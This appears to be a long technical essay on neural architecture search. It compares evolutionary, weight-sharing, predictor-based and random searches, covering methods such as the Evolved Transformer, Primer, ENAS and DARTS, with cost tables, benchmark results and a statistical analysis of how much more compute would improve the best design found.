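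By 2019, the Transformer had replaced recurrent networks as the leading design for translation. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) tried to improve it with an evolutionary search. A translation Transformer has an encoder, which processes the original sentence, and a decoder, which produces the translation. The paper searched for one cell for each, with six blocks in the encoder cell and eight in the decoder cell so that the search space would include the Transformer itself. Each design required 156 choices, and there were about 7 × 10^115 possible designs.

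"The Evolved Transformer" deliberately used a search space that was less tuned than those in earlier research. It supplied human knowledge through the starting point instead, by filling the initial population with Transformers. To measure how much this helped, the paper compared searches that started from Transformers with searches that started from random designs, using the same method and about the same compute limit. On English–German translation, the best networks from the searches that started from Transformers had an average perplexity of 4.50, compared with 4.75 for the Transformer itself. The searches that started from random designs reached only 5.23, which was worse than the human-designed Transformer even after thousands of trials.

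Fully training a Transformer took ten hours on one TPU, Google's own AI chip. David So and colleagues looked for a shorter test that would predict the final results but found none reliable enough, so they stopped weak candidates early. In the main search, the first 5,000 candidates each trained for 60,000 steps, and their average score became a hurdle. Later candidates trained beyond 60,000 steps only if they cleared it. After another 5,000 candidates, the program set a second hurdle for those that had cleared the first. This method can reject a design that learns slowly at first but would have scored best in the end.

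To check whether the hurdles helped, So and colleagues also ran searches that gave every candidate the same amount of training. These searches began with Transformers and used equal total compute.

| Training steps per candidate | Candidates | Average perplexity of the best network |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 29,714 | 4.57 |
| 30,000 | 14,857 | 4.53 |
| 180,000 | 2,477 | 4.58 |
| 300,000 | 1,486 | 4.61 |

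Doubling the number of candidates from 14,857 to 29,714 made the average result slightly worse, because each candidate got half as much training. The differences are small and each figure averages only three searches, so they don't establish the best balance between the number of candidates and the training each one gets. They suggest that trying many more candidates can achieve very little if each one is trained too little as a result.

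The main search trained 15,000 candidates on 270 TPUs. More than 13,000 of the candidates failed to clear the first hurdle. The search used 979 million training steps, or about 1,360 TPU-days if each step took as long as it did for the original Transformer. Without hurdles, the same number of candidates would have needed 3.6 billion steps.

The winning design, the Evolved Transformer, kept the upper part of each cell almost unchanged and added branches with wide convolutions lower down. Its advantage over the Transformer shrank as the models grew, from 0.7 BLEU with about 7 million weights to 0.5 with about 60 million and 0.2 with more than 200 million. So and colleagues suspected that the large models were overfitting, or fitting their training examples too closely, and they got better results by adding layers as well as width. Their best model set a record of 29.8 BLEU, up from 29.7.

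In a February 2019 draft, So and colleagues wrote that the large Evolved Transformer was twice as efficient as the Transformer in arithmetic operations. In the abstract of the final version, they instead wrote that it matched the original large Transformer with 37.6% fewer weights.

### Searching for the learning algorithm

All these searches relied on gradient descent. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Real, Liang, So and Le used evolution to search for the whole learning algorithm. Each candidate was a short program of basic mathematical operations, with separate parts for setting up the memory, making a prediction and learning from an example. The search had no built-in layers or gradients. It could start from empty programs, and it changed instructions at random and kept the programs that learned best.

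Evolution started from empty programs and produced neural networks that learn by gradient descent. The examples came from other neural networks with random weights, so a neural network was a natural solution. Real and his co-authors then reduced the bias towards known algorithms by using pairs of image classes from CIFAR-10 and a larger set of operations.

They also started some searches from an existing algorithm and changed the task. When the task made overfitting likely, evolution added something similar to dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. When the algorithm had to learn quickly, evolution shrank the learning steps over time, which is also standard practice.

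These results partly answer the objection that an architecture search can never find a new learning algorithm. A search over programs can find one, at least in principle, and this one reached gradient descent with very little human guidance. But researchers had been training neural networks by gradient descent since the 1980s, dropout and shrinking steps were also already known, and the tasks were very small. The experiments show that an open search can recover some of what people already know, but they come nowhere near showing that it can find a better way to learn.

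### Primer

*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar search to full-size language models. Each candidate was a program in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, and was built from operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. Attention, the part of a Transformer that lets each word draw on other words, was not a building block, but evolution could construct it from simpler operations. People fixed how the model received its text and how gradient descent trained it, and left the repeated part of the network open to the search.

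Most programs in such an open space fail. Of the random programs as long as a Transformer, 78% became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. When So and colleagues compared small searches that started from random programs with searches that started from copies of the Transformer, they concluded that a strong starting point was necessary. The search therefore still depended on a human design, even though its space was less restricted than NASNet's.

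The aim was to find the program with the lowest perplexity after 24 hours of training on one TPU. A candidate whose training steps took twice as long could still win if it learned three times as much from each step. With hurdles and shorter training runs, the average trial took about 1.1 hours, so the search could evaluate about 25,000 candidates in roughly 1,150 TPU-days. Training every candidate for the full 24 hours would have taken 25,000 TPU-days.

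Most of the gain came from two small changes. A standard Transformer passes numbers through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Primer then squares the result. The other change affects attention, which computes three sets of numbers for each word, called queries, keys and values. Primer blends each of these with the corresponding numbers for the two preceding words. The winning program also contained useless steps, such as multiplying some numbers by −1.12, and some changes that helped only in small models, so the researchers had to work out which parts were worth keeping.

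The size of the improvement depends on what Primer is compared with:

- With 35 million weights, on the task used in the search, it reached the original Transformer's final quality at least 1.7 times faster.
- With 537 million weights, it matched Google's T5 design with 4.2 times less compute. It matched Transformer++, which adds several hand-made improvements to the Transformer, with half the compute.
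- With 1.9 billion weights, it matched a Transformer similar to a small version of GPT-3 with a third of the compute.

The comparison with T5 makes the search look better than it was. The original T5 model took 15,700 TPU-hours to reach its final quality. Transformer++ reached the same quality in 4,600 hours and Primer in 3,800, so hand-made improvements accounted for most of the saving. Primer's lead over Transformer++ grew to a factor of two only with longer training. So and colleagues warn that researchers can inflate this kind of comparison by training the baseline for longer than necessary, because it then makes slow progress at the end. They copied T5's published settings to avoid choosing a flattering length.

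When they chose the best model size for each amount of compute, the results roughly followed a scaling law

l = a × c^(−k)

where l is the loss, c is the training compute, and a and k are constants fitted to the results. The different architectures had nearly the same k but different values of a. In other words, a better architecture acted like a fixed multiplication of the training compute. If this relationship continued to hold, a laboratory with a thousand times more compute would gain far more by training an ordinary Transformer with it than by switching to Primer at the old budget.

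The search could still save compute overall. The 1.9-billion-weight model trained for about 71,800 TPU-hours, while the whole search took about 27,500 on older and slower chips. Cutting one such training run by two-thirds would save more compute than the search used. With equal compute, Primer did better than the Transformer on 15 of 27 language tasks, the same on 10 and worse on two. But the models were orders of magnitude smaller than GPT-3. In models that fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, Primer was no better than Transformer++.

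### Costs and gains

The table below covers the searches meant to beat hand-made designs. Chip-days on different kinds of chips aren't equivalent. The last three columns include estimates based on the reported training times and number of chips.

| Search | Candidates | Compute | Chip-hours per candidate | Result against the best hand-made design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, images | 12,800 | up to 22,400 K40-days | up to 42 | 3.65% error against 3.46% |
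| Zoph and Le, language | up to 15,000 | not reported | not reported | perplexity 62.4 against 66.0 |
| NASNet | 20,000 | 2,000 P100-days | 2.4 | 82.7% correct against 81.5% (published) or 82.7% (SENet) |
| AmoebaNet-A | 20,000 | 3,150 K40-days | 3.8 | 82.8% correct against 81.5%; 83.9% when enlarged |
| Evolved Transformer | 15,000 | about 1,360 TPU-days | 2.2 | 29.8 BLEU against 29.7 |
| Primer | about 25,000 | about 1,150 TPU-days | 1.1 | equal quality for half the compute of Transformer++ |

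The number of candidates per search changed little in five years, and the largest search in the table tried only about twice as many as the first. Researchers used faster chips and shorter trials mainly to make searches cheaper or to take on harder tasks. None of them ran a working search with a thousand times more trials.

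## Making each trial cheaper

From 2018, new algorithms cut the computation needed for an architecture search from thousands of GPU-days to a few, and sometimes to less than one. The brute-force argument relies on a hardware speedup of about the same size. If a thousandfold gain were enough to find much better networks, some of these faster searches should have found them.

### ENAS and weight sharing

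In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) noticed that earlier searches threw away each candidate's weights after measuring its accuracy. Their method, ENAS, reuses those weights for other candidates.

ENAS trains one large network, or supernet, that contains every available operation at every position. A candidate is a part of the supernet, with some operations switched on and the rest ignored. If two candidates have the same operation in the same place, they use the same weights for it. The search alternates between two phases:

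1. The controller proposes candidates while the program trains the shared weights for one pass through the training images. Each batch of images changes only the weights that the current candidate uses.
2. The program freezes the shared weights and trains the controller, typically for 2,000 steps. The reward is a candidate's accuracy on a small batch of held-out images, so scoring it requires no training at all.

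At the end, the program scores a few of the controller's proposals and trains the best one from scratch.

The search for image cells took 11.5 hours on one GPU, compared with 2,000 GPU-days for NASNet. Pham and colleagues describe the saving as more than a thousandfold, and by these figures it was more than four thousandfold. The resulting network, trained with cutout, had 2.89% error on CIFAR-10, slightly worse than the 2.65% achieved by a NASNet with fewer weights.

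Pham and colleagues blame the gap on the final step, because the NASNet search fully trained many of its best candidates before choosing one. A later test doesn't support this explanation. In *DARTS*, Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018) ran ENAS eight times, briefly trained the resulting cells and picked the best. Its error was 2.91%.

ENAS also scored far more candidates than the NASNet search. It ran 2,000 controller steps after each of 310 passes through the data, producing at least 620,000 scores, though it probably scored some designs more than once. The NASNet search trained 20,000 candidates. ENAS didn't find a better network with thirty times as many scores, but each of its scores was much less reliable.

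On Penn Treebank, ENAS reached a perplexity of 55.8, much better than the 2016 search's 62.4. Most of that improvement probably came from newer training techniques, which researchers had already used to reach 57.3 with an ordinary LSTM. When Liu and colleagues trained the ENAS cell with their own code, it reached only 58.6.

### DARTS

ENAS still needed a controller to choose operations and learn from the scores. DARTS, Liu and colleagues' method, uses every operation at once in adjustable proportions, so gradient descent can select the operations.

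The first step is to replace each choice with a weighted mixture. If x is the input to a connection in the cell, the output is

ō(x) = Σ_o p_o × o(x), with p_o = exp(α_o) / Σ_o′ exp(α_o′)

where o is one of the candidate operations and α_o is a number that represents its strength. The second formula turns the strengths into positive proportions that add up to one. One candidate, called "zero", outputs nothing and stands for a missing connection.

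DARTS then has to find good strengths α and good network weights w. Liu and colleagues write this as a two-level problem:

minimise L_val(w*(α), α) over α, where w*(α) is the w that minimises L_train(w, α)

This is the usual goal of an architecture search, with a mixture α in place of a single design. L_train is the loss on the training images and L_val the loss on held-out ones. An exact solution would require a full training run before every change to α. DARTS instead estimates the result from a single training step:

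w*(α) ≈ w − ξ∇_w L_train(w, α)

where ξ is the size of the step. The program adjusts α a little on the held-out images, adjusts w a little on the training images, and repeats. Setting ξ to zero makes the search faster but raised the final error from 2.76% to 3.00%. The held-out images matter even more. When Liu and colleagues adjusted α and w in turn on the same pool of images, the best cell had 4.16% error.

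Finally, the program turns the mixture back into an ordinary cell. Ignoring "zero", it keeps the two strongest operations from different sources at each point where connections meet. It deletes the rest and discards the weights. The search uses a network of 8 cells. Researchers then build a wider network with 20 cells and train it from scratch.

Liu and colleagues ran four searches, each taking a day on one GPU, and spent another GPU-day choosing among the results. They also used their own code to retrain two cells from the compute-heavy searches, which allows a fairer comparison than the published figures. All the networks below are small, with about 3 to 5 million weights.

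| Cell | Search cost (GPU-days) | Published CIFAR-10 error | Error in tests by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A | 2,000 | 2.65% | 2.83% |
| AmoebaNet-A | 3,150 | 3.34% (without cutout) | 3.12% |
| AmoebaNet-B | 3,150 | 2.55% | not tested |
| ENAS | 0.5 (4 when repeated) | 2.89% | 2.91% |
| DARTS | 4 | 2.76% | 2.76% |

On image recognition, DARTS roughly matched NASNet-A with about a five-hundredth of the GPU time. The difference between their error rates, 2.76% and 2.83%, is smaller than the variation between training runs. DARTS did not beat the best evolved cell. On ImageNet, with a limit on arithmetic per image, the DARTS cell had 26.7% error, against 26.0% for NASNet-A and 24.3% for the best AmoebaNet.

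### ProxylessNAS

DARTS has to hold the results of every operation in memory, so researchers usually ran it on small networks and small images. *ProxylessNAS* (Cai, Zhu and Han, 2018), the MIT method for designing phone networks, also trains a supernet, but runs only one operation at each position, drawn at random according to the current proportions. To adjust the proportions, it draws two operations, compares them and shifts the balance towards the better one. The search then needs about as much memory as an ordinary training run.

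Cai and colleagues could therefore search on ImageNet itself. They also let every layer differ instead of repeating one cell. Their search took 200 GPU-hours, compared with 48,000 for NASNet, although they used newer chips. The network they found classified 74.6% of test images correctly and took 78 milliseconds per image on a phone. NASNet-A scored 74.0% and took 183 milliseconds.

MnasNet is a better comparison because it came from a Google search for networks that run fast on phones, whereas Google's NASNet search had not considered speed. MnasNet scored 74.0% and took 76 milliseconds. Its search trained 8,000 candidates for five passes each, which Cai and colleagues estimate would have taken 40,000 GPU-hours on their chips. ProxylessNAS thus found a somewhat better network with a two-hundredth of the compute.

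This is better evidence for the brute-force argument than ENAS or DARTS provides. But Cai and colleagues used the saving to make the scores more relevant, not to run more searches. They tested candidates on the real task and included their speed on the real hardware in the scores.

According to MIT News, the search also found that large filters work well on GPUs, though engineers had largely abandoned 7 × 7 filters because several smaller ones need less arithmetic. Han concluded, "The larger the search space, the more unknown things you can find." This space was still modest and was based on the hand-made MobileNetV2. Each block offered three filter sizes and two internal widths, and the search could leave some blocks out.

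### Early stopping and predictors

Researchers can also save compute without a supernet by estimating how well a candidate would perform after full training. *How Powerful are Performance Predictors in Neural Architecture Search?* (White, Zela and colleagues, 2021) compares 31 ways to do this. The methods differ in how much compute they need before the search starts and for each candidate.

Early stopping scores each candidate after a short training run and needs no preparation. A related method fits a curve to the early results and extends it to the end of training. Trained predictors need more preparation, because researchers first have to train a sample of candidates in full and then fit a statistical model that predicts accuracy from a description of the architecture. The model can then score each new candidate in under a second.

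A common way to judge a cheap score is Kendall's tau, which compares its ranking of n candidates with the ranking after full training:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means the rankings agree completely, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2.

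White and colleagues tested the methods on benchmarks of networks that other researchers had already trained. One benchmark contained 15,625 small image networks. At a preparation budget large enough to train about 55 of them, the best predictor was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. It reached a tau of 0.73, meaning it put about 86% of pairs in the right order.

On early stopping, *An Introduction to Neural Architecture Search for Convolutional Networks* (2020) cites evidence that rankings from short and full training runs are positively correlated if the runs are close enough in length. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) gives a case where they weren't close enough. Four language networks were trained for up to 3,600 passes through the data. One was second early on, only 0.1 perplexity behind the leader, but finished last, a full point behind.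 The ranking was still wrong after 300 passes.

### Scores without training

The fastest methods score a candidate network without training it. They give the network random weights, run one batch of data through it, and calculate the score from its response. For example, if an untrained network responds almost identically to different images, it will probably have trouble learning to tell them apart. *CoRA-NAS* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that calculating such a score takes between 10 and 700 milliseconds, about a hundred-thousandth of the time full training takes.

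The obvious baseline is to count the network's weights, since bigger networks tend to be more accurate. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (2023) found that the scores proposed by then were not necessarily better than counting weights or arithmetic operations. The scores were also much less reliable among highly accurate networks. That is a serious weakness because a search has to tell the best candidates from the merely good ones, which is harder than ruling out the bad ones.

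Newer scores haven't fully solved the problem. Yang, Wang and colleagues conclude that no single score reliably beats counting weights both when candidates differ in size and when they differ in how their parts connect. They therefore combine five scores, then briefly train a sample of candidates and use the results to correct the ranking. The brief training takes about 1% as much compute as full training.

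They report Spearman correlations, which run from −1 to 1 like tau but are usually higher for the same data. The combined method scored between 0.715 and 0.946 on four image benchmarks, and its lowest score was higher than the lowest score of any rival they tested. It did poorly on recurrent language networks. These figures come from the developers' own preprint, published in September 2026. *ZAPS* (2026), another paper on finding such scores, appeared the same month, so researchers evidently still see room for improvement.

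### Where shared weights go wrong

Weight sharing saved the most compute in the early searches, but its scores were poor predictors of how architectures would perform when trained separately. *NAS-Bench-1Shot1* (2020) compared the scores with the results of separate training, using up to 137,406 architectures. For DARTS and three other methods, the Spearman correlation during the search was between −0.25 and 0.3. ENAS showed some positive correlation in one search space and a negative correlation in two others. *SGAS* (2019) measured a Kendall's tau of 0.16 for the faster version of DARTS and −0.29 for the more accurate version. A tau of −0.29 means that the search put only about 35% of pairs in the right order, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

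One reason is that a shared weight has to work for many networks at once. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that shared weights suit an average of the candidates, so no single candidate can perform at its best, and a design that needs unusual weights will look worse than it is.

The scores are also unstable. In *Fitting the Search Space of Weight-sharing NAS with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020), researchers trained a supernet for 150 passes and used it to rank 10,000 candidates, then trained it for 12 more batches, about a tenth of a pass, and ranked them again. The tau between the two rankings was 0.547. Almost a quarter of the pairs had switched order, so a program that picks the top candidate is choosing partly at random.

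DARTS can also fail by choosing skip connections almost everywhere. A skip connection has no weights to train, so it passes on a useful signal from the start, while the convolutions beside it are still learning. Gradient descent therefore tends to increase its strength. This does little harm to the supernet, which still contains the convolutions, but the final step deletes them and leaves a cell that can hardly learn anything. Researchers call this performance collapse. In *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020) trace the instability of these methods to a more general problem. The search improves the supernet, but a good supernet doesn't necessarily contain good candidates.

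### Replies and repairs

*A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) lists several studies that did find a correlation between shared-weight scores and results from separate training, and calls weight sharing a useful tool. It also describes a study that found no correlation and attributed the good results entirely to very limited search spaces. White and colleagues note that searches with shared weights can perform well even though the weights sometimes rank candidates badly. Both can be true if most candidates are good, because a search that ranks them badly will still probably pick a good one.

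Researchers have tried several repairs:

- *Single Path One-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Uniform Sampling* (2019) trains one randomly chosen path at a time, with every path equally likely. The rankings still agree only partly with the real ones, and agree better in simpler search spaces.
- *FairNAS* (2019) investigates whether supernets rank badly because some operations get more training than others.
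- Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Ranking Correlation of Supernet with Candidates Enhancement and Progressive Training*, reduce the amount of sharing as training proceeds. Their method won the supernet track of a 2021 competition.
- Dong, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided One-shot Neural Architecture Search*, use a count of arithmetic operations and a training-free score to steer the supernet towards a plausible ranking.
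- *Λ-DARTS* (2022) tries to prevent collapse by coordinating the choice of operations among cells.

Weight sharing remains in use. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still presents DARTS as a solution to the amount of computation that searching requires. But Yang, Wang and colleagues still list drawbacks of supernets, including biased rankings and the need to train a new supernet for every search space.

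### What the narrower search spaces contributed

The searches that used less compute also had fewer designs to choose from. Xie and colleagues report that researchers dropped some of NASNet's 13 operations because searches rarely used them. DARTS offered seven operations plus "zero", and cut the blocks in each cell from five to four. By Xie and colleagues' formulas, the NASNet space had at least 10^29 designs and the DARTS space about 10^18, or about a hundred billion times fewer. The later searches therefore relied partly on what the earlier, more compute-intensive ones had found.

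The smaller space doesn't explain most of the saving. DARTS runs every operation on every connection, so cutting 13 operations to 8 reduces its work by only about 40%. Pham and colleagues also saved compute in a much larger space, using ENAS to design whole 12-layer networks, with about 10^29 possibilities, in roughly seven hours. With extra pattern detectors, their best network had 3.87% error. The 2016 search reached 3.65% but took up to 22,400 GPU-days.

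In these experiments, using human knowledge to choose the search space improved quality more than adding compute did. When Pham and colleagues used ENAS to search for cells instead of whole networks, the error fell from 3.87% to 3.54%, and the network had only an eighth as many weights. The algorithm and the chip were the same, and the search took only a few hours longer. The NASNet search used a thousand times as much compute as ENAS, but its error was only slightly lower, at 3.41%.

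Once researchers have narrowed the space this much, there may be little left to find. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) reports that more than 200 architectures sampled from the DARTS space all came within one percentage point of each other on CIFAR-10 after full training. The training method mattered much more than the architecture. The best of 24 random cells in Liu and colleagues' tests had an error of only 3.29%. In September 2026, Yang, Wang and colleagues reported 2.81% for a cell that their method chose from the DARTS space, about the same as DARTS had achieved eight years earlier.

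The experiment may be unfair to brute force, because the algorithms reduced the compute per trial by using less accurate scores, whereas faster hardware would let researchers train every candidate properly. But even with perfect scores, a search can't find designs outside its space. On a benchmark with 15,625 architectures, the best one correctly classifies 73.37% of images in CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Yang, Wang and colleagues' low-compute method found one that scores 73.32%, so training every candidate in full could have gained only another 0.05 percentage points. Faster hardware would help more in wider spaces, where low-compute scores are less reliable and researchers have more reason to train candidates separately.

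## How much better the best find gets as more candidates are tried

Suppose a laboratory trains every candidate separately and uses faster hardware to try a thousand times as many. How much better the best candidate gets depends on how quality is distributed among the candidates. The simplest assumption is a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which most designs are close to average and very few are far above it. Spread is usually measured in standard deviations, and about two-thirds of candidates in a normal distribution lie within one standard deviation of the mean.

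### The best of N random draws

If a search draws N candidates independently, the expected quality of the best one, in standard deviations above the mean, is

E_N = ∫ x × N × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at quality x and Φ(x) is the share of candidates below x. The formula weights each quality by the chance that one candidate has it and the other N − 1 fall short of it. For large N, the result grows roughly like √(2 ln N), which is very slow.

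| Candidates tried | Expected best, exact scores | Noise as large as the true spread | Noise three times the true spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.02 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 1.22 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 3.10 | 1.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | 1.54 |

If scores are exact, going from a thousand trials to a million raises the best score by about 1.6 standard deviations, and going from a million to a billion would add only about 1.2 more.

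A related result doesn't depend on the bell curve. If candidates arrive in random order, the n-th one has a 1/n chance of beating all the earlier ones. A blind search therefore improves on its previous best about 7.5 times on average in the first thousand trials, counting the first trial as an improvement, and about 6.9 more times in the next 999,000.

Long runs without improvement are normal in a blind search. After 64 trials, such a search has a 50% chance of finding nothing better in the next 64. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) describes a search that ends its first phase after 64 trials in a row without improvement or after 160 trials in total, whichever comes first.

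### Choosing a winner from noisy scores

The last two columns of the table allow for errors in measurement. Suppose each score is the candidate's true quality plus random noise, with standard deviations σ_true and σ_noise. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(σ_true² + σ_noise²), and the top score lies E_N times that far above the mean. But the top candidate probably owes part of its lead to luck. On average, only a share σ_true² / (σ_true² + σ_noise²) of the lead is real. Multiplying the two gives

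expected true quality of the winner = E_N × σ_true × [σ_true / √(σ_true² + σ_noise²)]

Noise shrinks the winner's lead over the mean by the factor in square brackets. When the two spreads are equal, this factor is 0.71, so the winner of a million noisy trials is 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.2 for the winner of a thousand exact trials. With a thousand candidates, then, removing the noise helps almost as much as trying a thousand times more.

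A laboratory with enough compute for a million noisy trials could instead train 100,000 candidates ten times each and average the scores. That cuts the variance of the noise, σ_noise², to a tenth, and the winner's expected quality rises from 3.4 to about 4.2. Averaging reduces only random errors, so it doesn't help if the wrong designs consistently score best in small networks.

### When the formula fails

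The formula assumes that exceptional designs become rare as quickly as a bell curve implies. If quality instead has a heavy tail, outliers are much more common. Suppose the share of designs with quality above x falls in proportion to x^(−a). The best of N then grows in proportion to N^(1/a), so with a = 3, a thousandfold increase in trials makes the best find ten times better. Accuracy can't grow this way because it stops at 100%, but other measures could, such as how much training compute a design saves.

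The formula also assumes that every draw is independent of the earlier ones. An evolutionary search starts from its previous finds, so its gains can accumulate. If the variants of any design have the same normal spread around their parent, a thousand trials in one batch gain 3.2 standard deviations, while ten rounds of 100, each starting from the last winner, gain about 25. Real searches can't sustain this rate, because helpful changes become scarcer as designs improve. Even in this example, more chips help such a search little if the number of rounds stays the same. Making each round a thousand times larger raises the gain per round only from 2.5 to 4.4 standard deviations.

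Even in a blind search, the number of designs above a fixed threshold rises in proportion to the number of trials, so a steadily rising number of discoveries doesn't show that a search has escaped the slow growth of E_N. This applies to ASI-Arch, a 2025 search run by language models, whose reported count of successful designs rose almost in proportion to compute.

### A search space with every network trained

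Researchers usually have to guess how design quality is distributed, because they never test most of the designs in a space. *NAS-Bench-101* (Ying, Klein and colleagues, 2019) defined a space small enough to train every network in it. Each network contains nine copies of one cell in a fixed layout. A cell has at most seven nodes, including its input and output, and at most nine connections. Every node between the input and output is a 3 × 3 convolution, a 1 × 1 convolution or a pooling step.

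There are about 510 million ways to write down such a cell, but only about 423,000 distinct networks remain after removing invalid cells and those that describe the same computation. Ying and colleagues trained each network on CIFAR-10 for 4, 12, 36 and 108 passes through the data, with three runs at each length. Training the resulting five million models took over 100 TPU-years. Anyone can now simulate a search by looking up the results in a table.

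Most of the networks classify more than 90% of test images correctly. The best averages 94.32%, while a cell modelled on ResNet, a standard human-designed network, scores 93.12%. Trying every design in the space therefore found a network that is 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the ResNet-like cell and makes about 17% fewer errors.

The very best networks are rare. Eleven others come so close to the top one that three training runs each can't reliably separate them, and a random draw has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of hitting one of these twelve. A thousand random draws would have about a 2% chance of including one, and a million would almost certainly include one. The extra draws would improve accuracy much less than they improve these odds, since the ResNet-like cell is only 1.2 points below the top network.

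Ying and colleagues ran each search method 500 times on the table. Each run had a simulated budget of 115 TPU-days, enough for roughly 5,000 networks.

- Random search kept improving, but slowly.
- The ageing evolution of Real and colleagues pulled ahead after about 25 networks. It matched random search's final result in about a fifth of the time and continued to improve. Two methods that use statistical models to choose candidates did about as well.
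- Reinforcement learning overtook random search at about the same point as evolution, but then approached the best network much more slowly.
- Hyperband, which drops weak candidates after short training runs, didn't deliver its usual savings, because short runs ranked the networks too differently from long ones.

Evolutionary search works here because similar cells tend to have similar accuracy. Ying and colleagues counted how many single changes, such as adding a connection or replacing an operation, separate one cell from another. The similarity in accuracy extends to about six changes, and 35.4% of the search space lies within six changes of a top network. An evolutionary search therefore often starts close enough to one of the best designs to reach it by repeatedly modifying cells that score well, while a random search has to pick one directly.

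A fivefold saving is useful but far short of a thousandfold, and it comes from a small search space. The networks were also less accurate than the best of the time, because Ying and colleagues left out advanced training techniques and more complex cells. All the networks used the same training settings, which might have put some designs at a disadvantage. In a separate test on smaller datasets, tuning the settings for each design barely changed their ranking, with a Spearman correlation of 0.92.

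*NAS-Bench-201* (2020) introduced the 15,625 networks on which Yang, Wang and colleagues later tested their low-compute scores, and it allows the same kind of comparison on three image collections. *LESS* (Gandhi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier results averaged over 500 runs. Evolution found networks with 93.92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 71.84% on the harder CIFAR-100, while random search reached 93.70% and 71.04%. ENAS and DARTS averaged only 54.30% on CIFAR-10 in the same list, so random search with properly trained candidates can do far better than a more sophisticated method with misleading scores.

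### Random search as a competitor

The random baselines in early papers on fast searches were very weak. Pham and colleagues evaluated one random design, and Liu and colleagues tried eight for their language task. By the formula for E_N, the best of eight draws lies only 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so it is a poor measure of what random search can do.

In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar gave random search about as much compute as DARTS. Their program starts many random designs on short training runs, keeps the best quarter, trains them four times as long, and repeats. On Penn Treebank, it tried more than 300 designs in two GPU-days. They also tested random search with weight sharing, which is the same idea as ENAS without the controller. This version trains a supernet on randomly chosen designs, uses it to score 2,000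 more, and then trains the best from scratch.

| Method on Penn Treebank | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| Random search, 8 designs | 59.4 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 57.3 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 |
| ENAS, published result | 56.3 |
| Ordinary LSTM with tuned training settings | 56.3 |
| DARTS | 55.7 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 |
| LSTM with a hand-designed output layer | 54.4 |

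(The ENAS figure is the one Li and Talwalkar list, not the 55.8 in Pham and colleagues' paper.)

Random search with weight sharing narrowly beat every other architecture search in the table. When Li and Talwalkar repeated it with different random numbers, the result was 56.5 instead of 55.5. That difference is larger than the method's 0.2-point lead over DARTS, so the ranking of the two is uncertain. Li and Talwalkar also found that none of twelve recent papers on new search methods provided everything needed to reproduce the published results exactly.

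The LSTM rows matter more for the brute-force argument. People gained as much by tuning an existing design's training settings as ENAS did by searching for a new cell, and changing the output layer gave better results than any of the searches.

On CIFAR-10, random search with early stopping found a network with 2.85% error, compared with 2.89% for ENAS and 2.76% for DARTS. Li and Talwalkar accept that DARTS still beat this baseline, but they argue that its lead was much smaller than earlier comparisons had suggested.

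*Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Sciuto, Yu and colleagues, 2019) compared the networks that search methods return with networks picked at random from the same space. In the first version, from February 2019, Sciuto and colleagues wrote that random selection did better on average than the leading search methods. They later wrote only that the two performed similarly. Even the weaker claim is a serious problem for methods meant to choose good networks.

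### Search method, search space and training recipe

A good final network may owe its accuracy to the search, to the people who designed the search space, or to the way researchers trained the winner. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, by Antoine Yang, Pedro Esperança and Fabio Carlucci, separates these sources. They took eight fast search methods and five image collections. For each pairing, they ran the search eight times, drew eight random networks from the same space, and trained all of them with that method's own code. They then calculated the relative improvement

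RI = 100 × (Acc_search − Acc_random) / Acc_random

where the two accuracies are averages. Since both groups share a search space and a training recipe, the difference measures the search method alone.

The searched networks were worse than the random ones in 13 of the 40 comparisons. The difference ranged from −3.44%, for ENAS on CIFAR-100, to +2.87%, for StacNAS, also on CIFAR-100. The average over all 40 was only +0.14%. One method, P-DARTS, beat random selection on all five collections, by between 0.20% and 1.20%.

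Yang, Esperança and Carlucci also took random networks from the DARTS space and varied how they trained them. These are the effects they measured on CIFAR-10:

| Change | Effect on accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| From the simplest training recipe to the most advanced | more than 3 |
| From a random network to a searched one, best of the eight methods | 0.69 |
| From the DARTS operations to a deliberately worse set | 0.18 |
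| Retraining the same network with different random numbers | 0.13 on average, 0.39 at most |

With the most advanced recipe, the best of just eight random networks reached 98.15%, a quarter of a percentage point below the record at the time. Changing the operations had little effect, which suggests that much of the quality comes from the human-designed overall layout.

We can use the same experiments to estimate how much trying a thousand times as many candidates would help in this space. The 214 random networks trained in full averaged 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The worst scored 96.18% and the best 97.56%, a wider range than the one point stated in the paper's introduction. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best of 214 would be about 97.67%. The real distribution therefore has a shorter tail at the top, but it has a longer one at the bottom, where the worst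 network is 3.7 standard deviations below the mean.

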